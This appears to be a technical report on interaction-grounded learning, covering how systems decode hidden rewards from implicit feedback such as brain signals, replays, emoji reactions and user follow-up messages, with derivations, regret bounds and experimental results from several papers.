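| Only the feedback image | 82.2% | 4.3 |

Hiding the reward lowered the score by 3.4 points, about twice the standard error of that difference. Seeing the result of only one guess per image rather than the correct digit lowered it by 5 points. The test was favourable because the feedback was designed to satisfy the independence assumption and zeros are easy to tell from ones.

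Even so, training often ended at the reversed solution. The correct solution has the highest score overall, but an algorithm that improves its score in small steps can get stuck at the reversed one. The researchers used two remedies. First, they restarted training until the score passed a threshold, because a reversed solution can't score much more than 0.1 on this task. Second, if a decoder classed more than half of the feedback to random guesses as success, they flipped it. Neither remedy requires seeing a reward, but both rely on knowing that random guesses usually fail.

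### Why clustering the feedback is not enough

Sorting the feedback images into two groups and treating the rarer group as success could also solve the digit task, but Xie and colleagues use ten versions of the task to prove that this approach can't work in general. In version 3, a correct guess produces an image of a 3, and a wrong guess produces an image of one of the other nine digits, chosen at random. The other versions follow the same rule with their own digits.

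Random guesses are right 10% of the time, so in version 3 an image of a 3 makes up 10% of the feedback. The other nine digits split the remaining 90% equally, so each also makes up 10%. The feedback therefore looks the same in all ten versions, and a method that uses only the feedback must produce the same decoder for all of them. Suppose that decoder gives its lowest score to images of a 0. In version 0, where a 0 means success, the policy with the highest decoder score guesses wrong every time.

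The contrast with a random policy works because it uses the contexts and actions as well as the feedback. In version 3, images of a 3 appear only when the guess matches the context. A decoder that treats a 3 as success scores 0.9 with a perfect policy. One that treats a 4 as success scores at most 0.011, which it reaches with a policy that always guesses wrong. The proof applies to any method that decodes the reward from the feedback alone.

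### Three assumptions about feedback

Later work relaxes the assumption that feedback depends only on the reward. Maghakian and colleagues point out that, for a recommender, this assumption would mean all users express their preferences in the same way for all content. One alternative lets feedback also depend on the action, and another lets it also depend on the context.

| Feedback depends on | Example where this holds | Example where it breaks | Where random actions must usually fail |
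|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | A household says "cheers" after any good answer | A brain signal still resembles the one recorded before the action | On average |
| Reward and action | A brain signal mixes seeing a number with judging whether it is right | One user says "wicked" as praise and another as a complaint | For each action |
| Reward and context | One user replays videos she likes and another shares them | A user laughs at good comedies and cries at good dramas | For each context |

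The last column shows what each relaxation requires in exchange. If the meaning of feedback can differ between users, the system has to work out separately for each user whether it has the reward reversed. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, require the expected rewards of the $K$ actions to add up to less than $K/2$ in every context. A user who likes 80% of videos would violate this condition even if everyone else liked very few. They also require the best action in each context to have a high enough expected reward. Their algorithms build on Maghakian and colleagues' action decoder and were the first with a proven limit on regret for this kind of feedback. All this work deals with single decisions, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to interactions of several steps only in 2026.

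Nobody can check the assumptions directly, because the reward is hidden, but recorded feedback can contradict them. If feedback depends only on a reward with two values, the rates of all kinds of feedback must vary together. Suppose users replay one video 10% of the time and share it 5% of the time, and replay another 30% of the time and share it 15%. A third video with a replay rate of 20% must then have a share rate of 10%. If its share rate is 5%, either the feedback depends on something besides the reward or the reward has more than two values. The same check works for the weaker assumptions if one compares contexts for a single action, or actions for a single user. Passing the check doesn't prove the assumptions, because a difference between long and short videos could produce the same pattern.

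When the feedback does contain traces of the context or action, one can try to remove them first. Xie and colleagues note that neuroscientists routinely subtract the part of a brain signal that the experimental conditions predict. But the reward itself depends on the context and action, so subtracting everything that the two together predict would remove most of the evidence about which actions are good.

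### Feedback that contains the action

Xie and colleagues (2022) return to the computer that guesses a number from a person's brain signals, but in their version the person's reaction depends on both the number on the screen and whether it is right. In a simplified version with ten numbers, the feedback is the displayed number if the guess is wrong and the next number if it is right, with 1 following 10.

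The 2021 method fails here. A perfect policy and random guessing both produce each of the ten numbers equally often as feedback, so the perfect policy scores zero with any decoder that uses only the feedback. A policy that always displays a 1 is right only 10% of the time, but it gets a 1 back in 90% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing. It therefore scores 0.8 with a decoder that treats a 1 as success.

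The 2022 method avoids this by analysing each action separately. Among the rounds in which the computer displayed a 1, the number on the screen is always the same, so only the reward can link the context to the feedback. The method looks for a function of the context, $f(x)$, and a decoder, $\psi(y)$, that vary together as strongly as possible. If the action succeeds in a fraction $\rho$ of its rounds, their covariance is

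$$\operatorname{Cov}(f,\psi)=\rho(1-\rho)(f_1-f_0)(\psi_1-\psi_0),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the averages of $f$ when the reward is 1 and 0. The covariance is largest when both functions separate success from failure as well as possible. In the example, the feedback to a displayed 1 is a 2 exactly when the person was thinking of a 1, so the decoder learns to separate 2s from 1s.

Swapping success and failure in both functions leaves the covariance unchanged, so the method needs another step to tell them apart for each action. It calculates how often the decoder reports success when the action is random, and flips the decoder if this is more than half the time. Here, 2s make up 10% of the feedback to a displayed 1, so a 2 means success. The method then passes the decoded feedback for every action to an ordinary contextual-bandit algorithm as if it were observed rewards.

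This method requires the reward for each action to vary with the context. If everyone had the same chance of liking a video, the covariance would be zero and the method would learn nothing from the reactions to it. The method also needs much more data when there are many actions. In the paper's guarantee, doubling the number of actions requires about eight times as many rounds for the same error, other things being equal.

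The researchers tested the method on 271 classification datasets with at least three classes, where the action was a guess at the class. The feedback was a pair of numbers, one giving the guess and the other whether it was right, but the method had no information about what either number meant.

| Method | Accuracy on all 271 datasets | Accuracy on the 83 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the same class | 25.3% | 22.6% |
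| 2021 method | 15.7% | 11.9% |
| 2022 method | 35.7% | 50.1% |
| Contextual bandit that sees the reward | 58.0% | 58.4% |

The 2021 method did worse than always guessing the same class. The 2022 method came much closer to the bandit's performance on the largest datasets, which is consistent with its need for a lot of data. The feedback included the reward as a separate number, so these results show that the method can find the reward, but not that it can extract one from a complicated signal.

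A second, harder test used a simulator based on real brain scans to generate signals for a person imagining a 7, 8 or 9. Each signal was a weighted average of the response to the displayed number and the judgement of whether it was right. At noise levels of 1%, 5% and 10%, the 2022 method guessed correctly 89%, 77% and 64% of the time, while the 2021 method stayed close to 33%, the rate for random guessing. A real brain may not combine the two responses as neatly as the simulation did.

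### Noisy feedback

Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, return to the assumption that feedback depends only on the reward, and use it as a training goal. Their method relies on mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another and is zero only if the two are independent. If $R_\psi$ is the decoded reward, the method looks for the decoder that minimises

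$$I(y;\,x,a\mid R_\psi)-\beta\, I(x,a;\,R_\psi).$$

The first term is small if the context and action add no information about the feedback once the decoded reward is known. Training on this term alone can produce a decoder that fits the noise in the feedback. The second term counteracts this by favouring decoded rewards that depend on the context and action, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Mutual information is hard to calculate for images, so two extra neural networks estimate the terms while the decoder trains.

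A decoder and its opposite get the same score, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 doesn't change how much information they carry. Hu and colleagues therefore choose between the two afterwards, keeping the one that classifies less than half of the random actions as successes. The 2021 method does score the two differently, giving the correct solution to the digit task 0.9 and the reversed one 0.1.

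They repeated the digit experiment with some of the feedback images replaced by others. Some replacements were a letter "t" for a correct guess or "f" for a wrong one. Others were a digit that depended on the reward and also on the guess, the context or both. Without any replacements, the new method's accuracy was 81.6%, close to the older method's 82.2%. With them, the difference was large:

| Replacement image | 2021 method, 10% replaced | New method, 10% replaced | 2021 method, 30% replaced | New method, 30% replaced |
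|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter "t" or "f" | 25.0% | 71.0% | 16.8% | 57.8% |
| Digit that depends on the guess | 21.6% | 73.6% | 16.4% | 42.8% |
| Digit that depends on the context | 15.4% | 72.1% | 24.6% | 51.4% |
| Digit that depends on both | 20.6% | 65.2% | 18.5% | 50.3% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the older method's collapse to noise, which makes the feedback for success and failure harder to tell apart, but this can't be the whole explanation. With 10% letters, a decoder that read only the zeros and ones would still have a quality of about 0.9. Together with a perfect policy it would score 0.81, while a reversed solution could score at most 0.1. The right answer therefore still scores higher under the 2021 objective, so the problem is probably in training, which was prone to end at the reversed solution even without noise.

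The new method's accuracy also varies between training runs and depends on the choice of $\beta$. With 10% of images replaced, accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 to 16 points between runs, depending on the kind of noise. Without noise, accuracy was 56% at $\beta=0$, 70% at 5, 82% at 10 and 73% at 20. Researchers who have hidden the reward themselves can use these figures to pick the best setting, but someone with a real record of unlabelled feedback has no true rewards to measure accuracy against.

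## Predicting the action from context and feedback

The methods described so far average over many contexts, so they work only if a given kind of feedback means the same thing in all of them. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives an example in which the meaning differs. Lassie the dog wags her tail when she likes her dinner, while Garfield the cat wags his when he is outraged by his. In a record that mixes the two, wags could follow good and bad dinners equally often, and the average would not show what either animal likes.

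Maghakian and colleagues avoid such comparisons by working on one interaction at a time. They train their action decoder, $q(a\mid x,y)$, by ordinary classification, which needs no reward labels because the record includes the system's action in every round. They call the approach inverse kinematics, after the robotics calculation that works out a movement from the resulting position. The decoder is useful because, under one assumption, its probabilities depend on the latent reward in a known way.

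### Where the reward enters

The system's policy, $\pi(a\mid x)$, is the prior, the probability of the action before we see any feedback. Bayes' rule gives

$$q(a\mid x,y)=\pi(a\mid x)\,\frac{P(y\mid x,a)}{P(y\mid x)}.$$

Feedback therefore makes an action more probable if it follows that action more often than it follows the system's actions in general. This formula doesn't mention the reward. To bring it in, we split the probability of the feedback according to the reward that the action earned:

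$$P(y\mid x,a)=\sum_r P(r\mid x,a)\,P(y\mid x,a,r).$$

The assumption applies to the last factor. If, once we know the context, the action affects the feedback only through the reward, then $P(y\mid x,a,r)$ equals $P(y\mid x,r)$. A second use of Bayes' rule turns $P(y\mid x,r)/P(y\mid x)$ into $P(r\mid x,y)/P(r\mid x)$, which leaves

$$q(a\mid x,y)=\sum_r P(r\mid x,y)\;\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,P(r\mid x,a)}{P(r\mid x)}.$$

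The first factor is the probability of each reward given the feedback, so it is a reward decoder. The fraction is the probability that the system took action $a$, given that the reward was $r$. For a given context, $q$ is therefore a weighted average of fixed action distributions, one for each possible reward, and the feedback affects only the weights.

So feedback can help predict the action only by changing these weights, and to do that it must carry information about the reward. Otherwise $q$ equals the prior. $q$ also equals the prior when every action is equally good, because the lists are then identical. In that case, as Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out, feedback can't reveal whether the shared reward is high or low. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) uses a similar quantity, the probability of an earlier action given a state reached later. This probability also equals the policy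 if the action didn't affect the chance of reaching that state.

If the assumption is false, $P(y\mid x,a,r)$ stays in the formula, and feedback can reveal the action directly. Suppose a user cries at half the showings of one sad video, whether or not she likes it, and never cries at other videos. Tears identify the sad video with certainty, so a rule that treats a high $q$ as a sign of reward will classify them as satisfaction. The derivation also works if feedback depends only on the reward, as Xie and colleagues (2021) assume, but not if it also depends on the action, as Xie and colleagues (2022) allow.

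### Five videos

Zhang and colleagues (2024) work out the formula for a system that chooses uniformly at random and a reward of 0 or 1. They also assume that the context and feedback together reveal the reward with certainty. Let $S(x)=\sum_b R(x,b)$ be the sum of the expected rewards of all $K$ actions. A random action then succeeds with probability $S(x)/K$, and the general formula reduces to

$$q(a\mid x,y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{R(x,a)}{S(x)} & \text{if the feedback signals } r=1,\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-R(x,a)}{K-S(x)} & \text{if the feedback signals } r=0.\end{cases}$$

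After a success, $q$ is the action's share of all successes, and after a failure it is the action's share of all failures.

Suppose an app chooses among five videos, and one user likes the first 90% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the app shows her each video 1,000 times, the first produces 900 successes and the others 100 each, for a total of 1,300. The first video accounts for $900/1300=0.692$ of the successes, and each of the others for $100/1300=0.077$. Of the 3,700 failures, the first video accounts for $100/3700=0.027$, and each of the others for $900/3700=0.243$.

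Even a perfect decoder would often be wrong here, so low accuracy is no reason to reject an action decoder. After a success, its best guess is the first video, which is right 69% of the time. After a failure, the best it can do is pick one of the other four, which is right 24% of the time. Overall, it is right 36% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

High accuracy, on the other hand, can be a warning. Under the assumption, feedback can't predict the action better than the reward itself would. With uniform actions, someone who knew the reward would be right at most

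$$\frac{\max_a R(x,a)+\max_a\,(1-R(x,a))}{K}\;\le\;\frac{2}{K}$$

of the time, or 40% with five actions. If a decoder identifies the video in 80% of new interactions, the feedback must reveal the video in some way other than through a two-valued reward. The crying user is one way this could happen.

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability once the outcome is known and its probability under the policy equals the mutual information between the action and the outcome. For the five videos this is 0.36 bits, while identifying the video takes 2.32 bits, so the reward lacks most of the information the decoder would need to identify it.

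### Two ambiguities

Maghakian and colleagues identify two reasons why even a perfectly trained $q$ doesn't determine the reward. The first is the mirror-image problem. If our user replays exactly the videos she likes, she leaves the same record as someone with opposite tastes who replays exactly the videos he dislikes. The remedy is again to assume that random actions usually fail, this time in every context.

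The other ambiguity is between noisy feedback and weaker preferences. Suppose a user replays the first video 92% of the time and each of the others 28% of the time. She may replay exactly the videos she likes, in which case the expected rewards are 0.92 and 0.28. Or the expected rewards may be 0.9 and 0.1, as before, and she also replays 20% of the videos she doesn't like. Both explanations imply the same $q$ for every kind of feedback, and random actions usually fail in both. Maghakian and colleagues choose the first by assuming that feedback reveals the reward with certainty.

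### Twice the prior

With these assumptions, $q$ is at most $1/(K-S(x))$ after a failure. If random actions fail more than half the time, $S(x)$ is less than $K/2$, so this limit is below $2/K$, which is twice the prior. Therefore, if $q$ for the action taken is more than twice the prior, the action must have earned a reward. With five videos, the prior is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.4.

| Video shown | Outcome | How often | $q$ for that video | True reward | Decoded reward |
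|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Success | 90% | 0.692 | 1 | 1 |
| First | Failure | 10% | 0.027 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other | Success | 10% | 0.077 | 1 | 0 |
| Any other | Failure | 90% | 0.243 | 0 | 0 |

The rule's only mistakes are in the third row. When the user likes the fourth video, her replay is a real success, but most replays follow the first video. The replay therefore lowers the probability that the app showed the fourth video from 0.2 to 0.077, and the rule counts the success as 0. The same replay counts as 1 after the first video and 0 after the fourth because the decoded reward depends on the action as well as the feedback.

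The decoded reward averages 0.9 for the first video and 0 for each of the others, whose true averages are 0.1. A system that maximises the decoded reward will still show the first video.

By the first formula in this section, $q$ exceeds twice the prior only if the feedback follows the action more than twice as often as it follows a random action. This condition is stricter than AIhub's description of the method as learning which actions lead to rarely observed feedback, because rare feedback doesn't trigger the rule by itself. If a user shares one video in a hundred regardless of its content, $q$ stays at 0.2 for all five videos after a share. Feedback that follows at least half of all random actions can't trigger the rule, because it can't follow any action more than 100% of the time.

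When the reward can also be negative, the rule detects both strong positive and strong negative reactions, and telling them apart requires more information. With only two reward values, the rule would classify the dog's rare shaking at a lawnmower as pleasure.

The rule can also miss the best action. After a success, the ratio of $q$ to the prior is the action's expected reward divided by the average over all actions, so the rule counts a success as a reward only if the action's expected reward is more than twice the average. If each action always succeeds or always fails in a given context, as Maghakian and colleagues' version of the rule assumes, every successful action meets this condition. But suppose a user likes the first video 50% of the time and the others 20% of the time. The average is 0.26, so a success with the first video gives $q=0.385$, just short of the required 0.4, and no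 success is counted as a reward.

### Why the estimate never exceeds the reward

Zhang and colleagues (2024) extend the rule to actions that succeed only some of the time, using a threshold that depends on how common rewards are. Their requirements of rare rewards and one good enough action become two known limits for every context:

- The expected rewards of all the actions add up to at most $\alpha$, which is less than $K/2$.
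- The best action has an expected reward of at least $\theta$, which is more than $\alpha/(K-\alpha)$.

The decoded reward is 1 if $q(a\mid x,y)\ge\theta/\alpha$ for the action taken, and 0 otherwise. In the first example, $\alpha=1.3$ and $\theta=0.9$, so the threshold is 0.692. In the second, $\theta=0.5$ lowers the threshold to 0.385, and successes with the first video now reach it.

To prove that the decoded reward never exceeds the true one, we only need to check failures, since a decoded reward of 0 or 1 can't exceed a true reward of 1. After a failure,

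$$q(a\mid x,y)=\frac{1-R(x,a)}{K-S(x)}\le\frac{1}{K-\alpha}<\frac{\theta}{\alpha}.$$

The first inequality holds because $R(x,a)$ is at least 0 and $S(x)$ is at most $\alpha$. The second is the condition on $\theta$, rearranged. The decoded reward is therefore 0 after every failure.

For the best action, $a^*$, the decoded reward equals the true one. We have just seen that they agree after a failure. After a success,

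$$q(a^*\mid x,y)=\frac{R(x,a^*)}{S(x)}\ge\frac{\theta}{\alpha},$$

so the decoded reward is 1, as it should be.

These two facts are enough to find the best policy. Let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's true average reward and $\hat V(\pi)$ its average decoded reward. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest decoded reward and $\pi^*$ is the policy that always takes the best action, then

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi^*)\;=\;V(\pi^*).$$

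The first step holds because the estimate never exceeds the true reward, the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises the estimate, and the last because the estimate is exact for the best action. No policy can do better than $\pi^*$, so $\hat\pi$ must be equally good. The argument would not hold if the estimate were too low for the best action or too high for any action.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a task with several steps, in which the last choice had the same reward probabilities as the first example, 0.9 and 0.1. The average decoded reward stayed slightly below the true average, but the gap closed as the policy improved and took the best action more often.

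### From a threshold to a ramp

The proof uses the exact $q$, but in practice we have only an estimate from a finite record. In the first example, a success with the first video gives a $q$ of exactly 0.692, which is also the threshold. If we estimate $q$ by counting from the 1,300 successes, the standard error is about 0.013, and the estimate falls below the threshold about half the time. When it does, every success with the first video counts as zero, and the system has nothing to learn from. More data would shrink the error, but the estimate would still be too low about half the time.

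Lowering the threshold helps the best action but can cause the same problem for another one. Suppose a user likes the first video 90% of the time, the second 80% and the other three 10%. The sum is 2.0, so a success with the second video gives $q=0.8/2.0=0.4$, which is exactly twice the prior. The second video's average decoded reward is 0 if $q$ is estimated as 0.39, but 0.8 if it is estimated as 0.41. Zhang and colleagues (2024) can guarantee that the average error in $q$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ recorded interactions, but with a hard threshold a tiny error in $q$ can change the decoded reward from 1 to 0.

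They therefore replace the jump with a ramp. After a failure, $q$ is at most $1/(K-\alpha)$, and after a success with the best action it is at least $\theta/\alpha$. The ramp starts halfway between these two values and reaches 1 at the higher one:

$$G(q)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } q<\theta/\alpha-\sigma,\\[0.5ex] \dfrac{q-(\theta/\alpha-\sigma)}{\sigma} & \text{if } \theta/\alpha-\sigma\le q<\theta/\alpha,\\[1.5ex] 1 & \text{if } q\ge\theta/\alpha,\end{cases}\qquad \sigma=\frac12\left(\frac{\theta}{\alpha}-\frac{1}{K-\alpha}\right).$$

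In the first example, failures give at most $1/3.7=0.270$ and successes with the best action give 0.692. Half the difference is $\sigma=0.211$, so the ramp rises from 0.481 to 0.692.

Both parts of the proof still hold. Failures fall below the start of the ramp and get 0, and successes with the best action reach the top and get 1. Any other success gets a value between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds the true reward of 1. An error in $q$ now changes the decoded reward by at most $1/\sigma$ times the error. If we estimate $q$ as 0.682 instead of 0.692, a success with the first video gets 0.95, where the hard threshold would have given 0. An error of less than 0.211 can't give a failure a positive reward.

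The ramp also limits the error if the analyst sets $\theta$ slightly too high. Suppose the best video succeeds 80% of the time instead of 90%, while the sum of expected rewards is still 1.3. Each success with that video then gives $q=0.615$. The hard threshold would miss all these successes, but the ramp counts each as 0.64.

The ramp gets steeper as rewards become more common, so the decoder has to be more accurate. If one of ten actions always succeeds and the rest always fail, the ramp runs from $q = 0.556$ to $q = 1$, and an error of 0.01 in $q$ changes the decoded reward by at most 0.02. If four of the ten always succeed, the ramp runs from $q = 0.208$ to $q = 0.25$, and the same error can change the decoded reward by 0.24.

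Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the ramp with a hard threshold on a handwritten-digit task, tuning the threshold over the same values for both. The ramp raised accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9% with one learning algorithm and from 89.4% to 90.3% with another. They describe this as a clear improvement, but each figure is an average of only four runs, and the standard deviations between runs were mostly around 4 points, so this evidence for the ramp is weaker than the theoretical case.

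The method is designed to find the best action, and even with the exact $q$, the ramp doesn't measure how good the other actions are. For the user who likes the first two videos 90% and 80% of the time, the ramp rises from 0 at $q=0.392$ to 1 at $q=0.45$. A success with the second video gives $q=0.4$ and counts as only 0.14, so this video's average decoded reward is 0.11 instead of 0.8. If the app lost the rights to the first video, the decoded rewards would give it little reason to prefer the second to the rest by more than a small margin.

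### When the conditions fail

Decodable feedback is probably the hardest of the proof's conditions to meet. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that their data from a commercial recommender contain accidental signals, and they leave the case where feedback can't be decoded perfectly for future work. In the first example, suppose the user replays every video she likes, but also some that she doesn't. This table shows the effect on the first video, whose true expected reward is 0.9.

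| Disliked videos she replays | $q$ for the first video after a replay | Average decoded reward, twice the prior | Average decoded reward, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.692 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.545 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.451 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.338 | 0 | 0 |

At 10% and 20%, the simple rule slightly overestimates the reward because it counts accidental replays as successes, while the ramp's estimate is far too low or zero. The simple rule happens to work better here because its threshold of 0.4 is lower. At 40%, both find no rewards at all, even though the user still replays the first video about twice as often as any other. A decoded reward of zero everywhere therefore doesn't show that the user likes nothing.

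The less rare rewards are, the better the best action has to be. With five actions, the best one has to succeed more than 35% of the time if the expected rewards add up to 1.3, more than 67% if they add up to 2.0, and more than 92% if they add up to 2.4. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a user with mild preferences, who likes one video 60% of the time and each of the others 40%, even though a random video fails more often than not.

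### Using a language model in hindsight

A chatbot has too many possible replies to try them all at random. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a related ratio that avoids this. They show the language model the user's next message, tell it to use that message to guide its answer, and calculate how probable its original reply has now become. In this report's notation, their learning signal is

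$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x,y)}{\pi(a\mid x)},$$

where $a$ is the reply and $y$ is the user's next message. They calculate the ratio for each token, so it can pick out the parts of a reply that caused a problem. In one of their examples, the user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" get strongly negative values. If the user instead asks for the product of 27 and 4, the values are close to zero throughout, just as an action decoder's probabilities stay at the prior when feedback is uninformative.

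The ratio resembles the one between $q$ and the prior, but it can have the opposite sign. If a user complains that a reply was too long, an action decoder should raise the probability of a long reply, because such complaints usually follow long replies. The prompted model lowers it, because it infers what it should have written. The method therefore doesn't need rewards to be rare. It relies on the model's ability to understand a complaint, whereas an action decoder can learn from signals whose meaning nobody knows in advance.

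Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about the user and the model, the log ratio for a whole reply equals the latent reward minus a normalising term. That term can depend on the reply, so the ratio and the reward may rank replies differently. In practice, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 real conversations selected for containing implicit feedback raised its score on a test of answer quality from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly selected conversations raised the score to 50.7% but slightly lowered performance on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The signal is useful for training, but these gains don't show that it measures the user's reward.

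## Running the action decoder: data, algorithms and results

To use an action decoder, a system first collects randomly chosen actions, or reweights logged actions to imitate random ones. It then trains the decoder, converts the decoder's probabilities into rewards, and trains a policy on those rewards. Mistakes at any step are easy to miss because the true reward, which would expose them, is hidden.

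### Imitating random actions

Most logs come from a policy that already works fairly well, so rewards in them are common. Suppose the app shows the first of five videos 80% of the time and each of the others 5%, and the user likes the first 90% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. She then likes 74% of what she sees. The rule that rewards an action when $q$ exceeds twice its prior never rewards her favourite, because the first video's prior is 0.8 and $q$ would have to exceed 1.6, which no probability can. When she dislikes one of the other videos, its $q$ rises from 0.05 to 0.17, so the rule counts her dislike as a success.

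Maghakian and colleagues prevent this by weighting each interaction when they train the decoder:

$$w=\frac{1}{K\,\pi(a\mid x)}.$$

In 1,000 interactions, the app shows the first video about 800 times, with a weight of 0.25, and each of the others about 50 times, with a weight of 4. Every video then has a total weight of about 200, as if the app had chosen uniformly at random.

The weights also make the estimates noisier, because much of the information comes from a few rare interactions. By a standard approximation, these 1,000 interactions give about as much information as 310 random ones. Weighting can't help with a video that the app never shows to a given user, and it requires the log to include the probability of each choice. The videos that Kuaishou inserted at random don't need weights.

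The decoder must also predict on interactions it hasn't trained on. A large network can memorise which action went with which feedback. Its $q$ would then be close to 1 for every recorded action, and the rule would count every interaction as a success. Maghakian and colleagues' algorithm therefore computes $q$ for each new interaction before training on it.

### Two ways to train the policy

Zhang and colleagues (2024) analyse two algorithms. Explore-then-exploit begins with $2N$ random rounds. It trains the decoder on half of them, uses the other half to find the policy with the highest decoded reward, and follows that policy for the rest of the $T$ rounds. Each random round costs at most 1 in regret, and the chosen policy falls short of the best one by an amount that shrinks with $1/\sqrt N$. The total regret is therefore at most about

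$$2N+\frac{C\,T}{\sqrt N},$$

where $C$ is larger when there are more actions or the ramp is steeper. A short random phase leads to a poor policy, and a long one wastes rounds. The best compromise makes $N$ proportional to $T^{2/3}$, and both terms then grow as $T^{2/3}$. If $C$ were 1, the best plan for a million rounds would include about 8,000 random ones, with a regret of at most about 24,000. Ten times as many rounds would raise this limit by a factor of 4.6.

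Making rewards more common steepens the ramp and raises this limit. With ten actions, the limit is about five times as high when four always succeed as when only one does.

Inverse-gap weighting also starts with random rounds to train the decoder, but then keeps learning. It maintains an estimate $\hat R(x,a)$ of each action's decoded reward. If $\hat a$ is the action with the highest estimate, every other action gets the probability

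$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{K+\omega\,\big(\hat R(x,\hat a)-\hat R(x,a)\big)},$$

and $\hat a$ gets the remainder. The number $\omega$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours the action that looks best. With five actions and $\omega=100$, an action that looks 0.8 worse than the best gets 1.2% of the choices, while one that looks 0.05 worse gets 10%. The algorithm therefore explores mainly among actions that might turn out to be the best.

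The regret of inverse-gap weighting is also of order $T^{2/3}$. With a finite list of candidate reward functions, learning the policy from visible rewards would add only a term of order $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, that term is 1,000 for a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$. In these guarantees, most of the regret comes from learning what the feedback means.

Zhang and colleagues compared the algorithms on handwritten digits, with feedback whose meaning depends on the context. The system guesses the digit in an image and receives another image, which shows the next digit up if the guess was right and the next digit down if it was wrong. An image of a 4 means success if the original was a 3 and failure if the original was a 5, so a decoder that gives each feedback image a single meaning can't solve this task.

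With inverse-gap weighting, the ramp's small advantage over a hard threshold was well within the spread between runs. The two algorithms differed much more clearly, with inverse-gap weighting reaching 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and explore-then-exploit only 75.9%. Explore-then-exploit chose its policy from 5,000 random guesses, only about 500 of them right, while inverse-gap weighting kept learning for another 55,000 rounds.

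### A third reward value

Maghakian and colleagues tested their method on millions of interactions from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. After each recommendation, a user could click, like, dislike or do nothing. With two reward values, the system increased the number of dislikes.

Users ignore most of what they see, so strong dislike can be as rare as delight. Suppose a user loves one of five videos, hates another and ignores the other three. Her reaction to either the loved or the hated video identifies that video with certainty, so $q$ is 1 and the rule gives both a reward of 1. The reward therefore doesn't favor the video she loves over the one she hates. In a simulation with this kind of user, the two-valued system alternated between pleasing and annoying users.

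The fix is a third value, so that the reward is 1 for satisfaction, 0 for indifference and −1 for dissatisfaction. To tell the two extremes apart, the system needs a "definitely negative" signal, such as a dislike button. This signal must never follow satisfaction and must follow dissatisfaction at least some of the time. The decoded reward becomes

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } q(a\mid x,y)\le 2/K,\\ -1/p & \text{if } q(a\mid x,y)>2/K \text{ and the feedback is definitely negative},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

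where $p$ is the share of dissatisfied reactions that include the definite signal. In one simulation, dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" 20% of the time and skipped the item otherwise. The system had no information about what skipping meant, but it quickly learned to avoid annoying these users. When dislikes were rarer, it learned more slowly.

The fix can fail because the analyst has to choose $p$ without observing it. Suppose the true value is 0.2. If the analyst chooses $p=0.2$, a dislike counts as −5 and a skip as 1, so an item the user hates averages −0.2, which is worse than the 0 for an item she ignores. If the analyst chooses $p=0.5$ instead, a dislike counts as only −2, so the hated item averages 0.4 and the system would rank it above the ignored one.

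The table shows the results for the image recommender, relative to a bandit with a reward formula that engineers designed by hand. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Decoded reward | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) | 1.34 (1.14–1.56) |
| Three values | 1.07 (1.00–1.15) | 1.03 (0.99–1.05) | 1.07 (0.75–1.27) |

With two values, dislikes were 1.34 times the baseline and likes were about 5% lower. With three, there was no clear difference from the baseline on any measure. Maghakian and colleagues call the three-valued version equivalent to the baseline, but the interval for dislikes, from 25% fewer to 27% more, is too wide to establish that. It also overlaps the interval for two values, so the evidence that the third value reduced dislikes is only suggestive. Still, the three-valued system came close to a hand-designed formula without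 anyone having to decide how much a click or a like is worth.

In a second comparison, from different dates, the three-valued system got 0.92 times as many dislikes as the baseline (interval 0.89 to 0.96). A bandit that maximised clicks got 1.31 times as many dislikes as the baseline (interval 1.23 to 1.35) and slightly fewer clicks than the three-valued system. The baseline was probably the hand-designed formula again. The paper names the click bandit as the baseline, but the bandit's figures would then all be 1.

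### Readers who react differently

In another simulation, Maghakian and colleagues created 100 users who reacted with 100 different words. Half the users used the words in the opposite sense to the other half. The decoder separated both the users and the words into two groups without any information about what the words meant.

Their news simulation is closer to a real application. It uses posts from May to November 2016 on the Facebook pages of ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and *The New York Times*. Each outlet's readers are a separate context, and the "angry" reaction is the definitely negative signal. The researchers compared the three-valued system with bandits that maximised either emoji reactions or comments. Facebook had used both signals in its own ranking, and at one point counted an emoji reaction as five times as valuable as a like.

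Only the three-valued system consistently chose posts that readers in all five groups enjoyed. Maximising emoji reactions maximised dissatisfaction among CBS and CNN readers, who often used emoji to express displeasure. Maximising comments worked well for CBS readers but had the same effect on readers of ABC, Fox and *The New York Times* as maximising emoji had on CBS and CNN readers.

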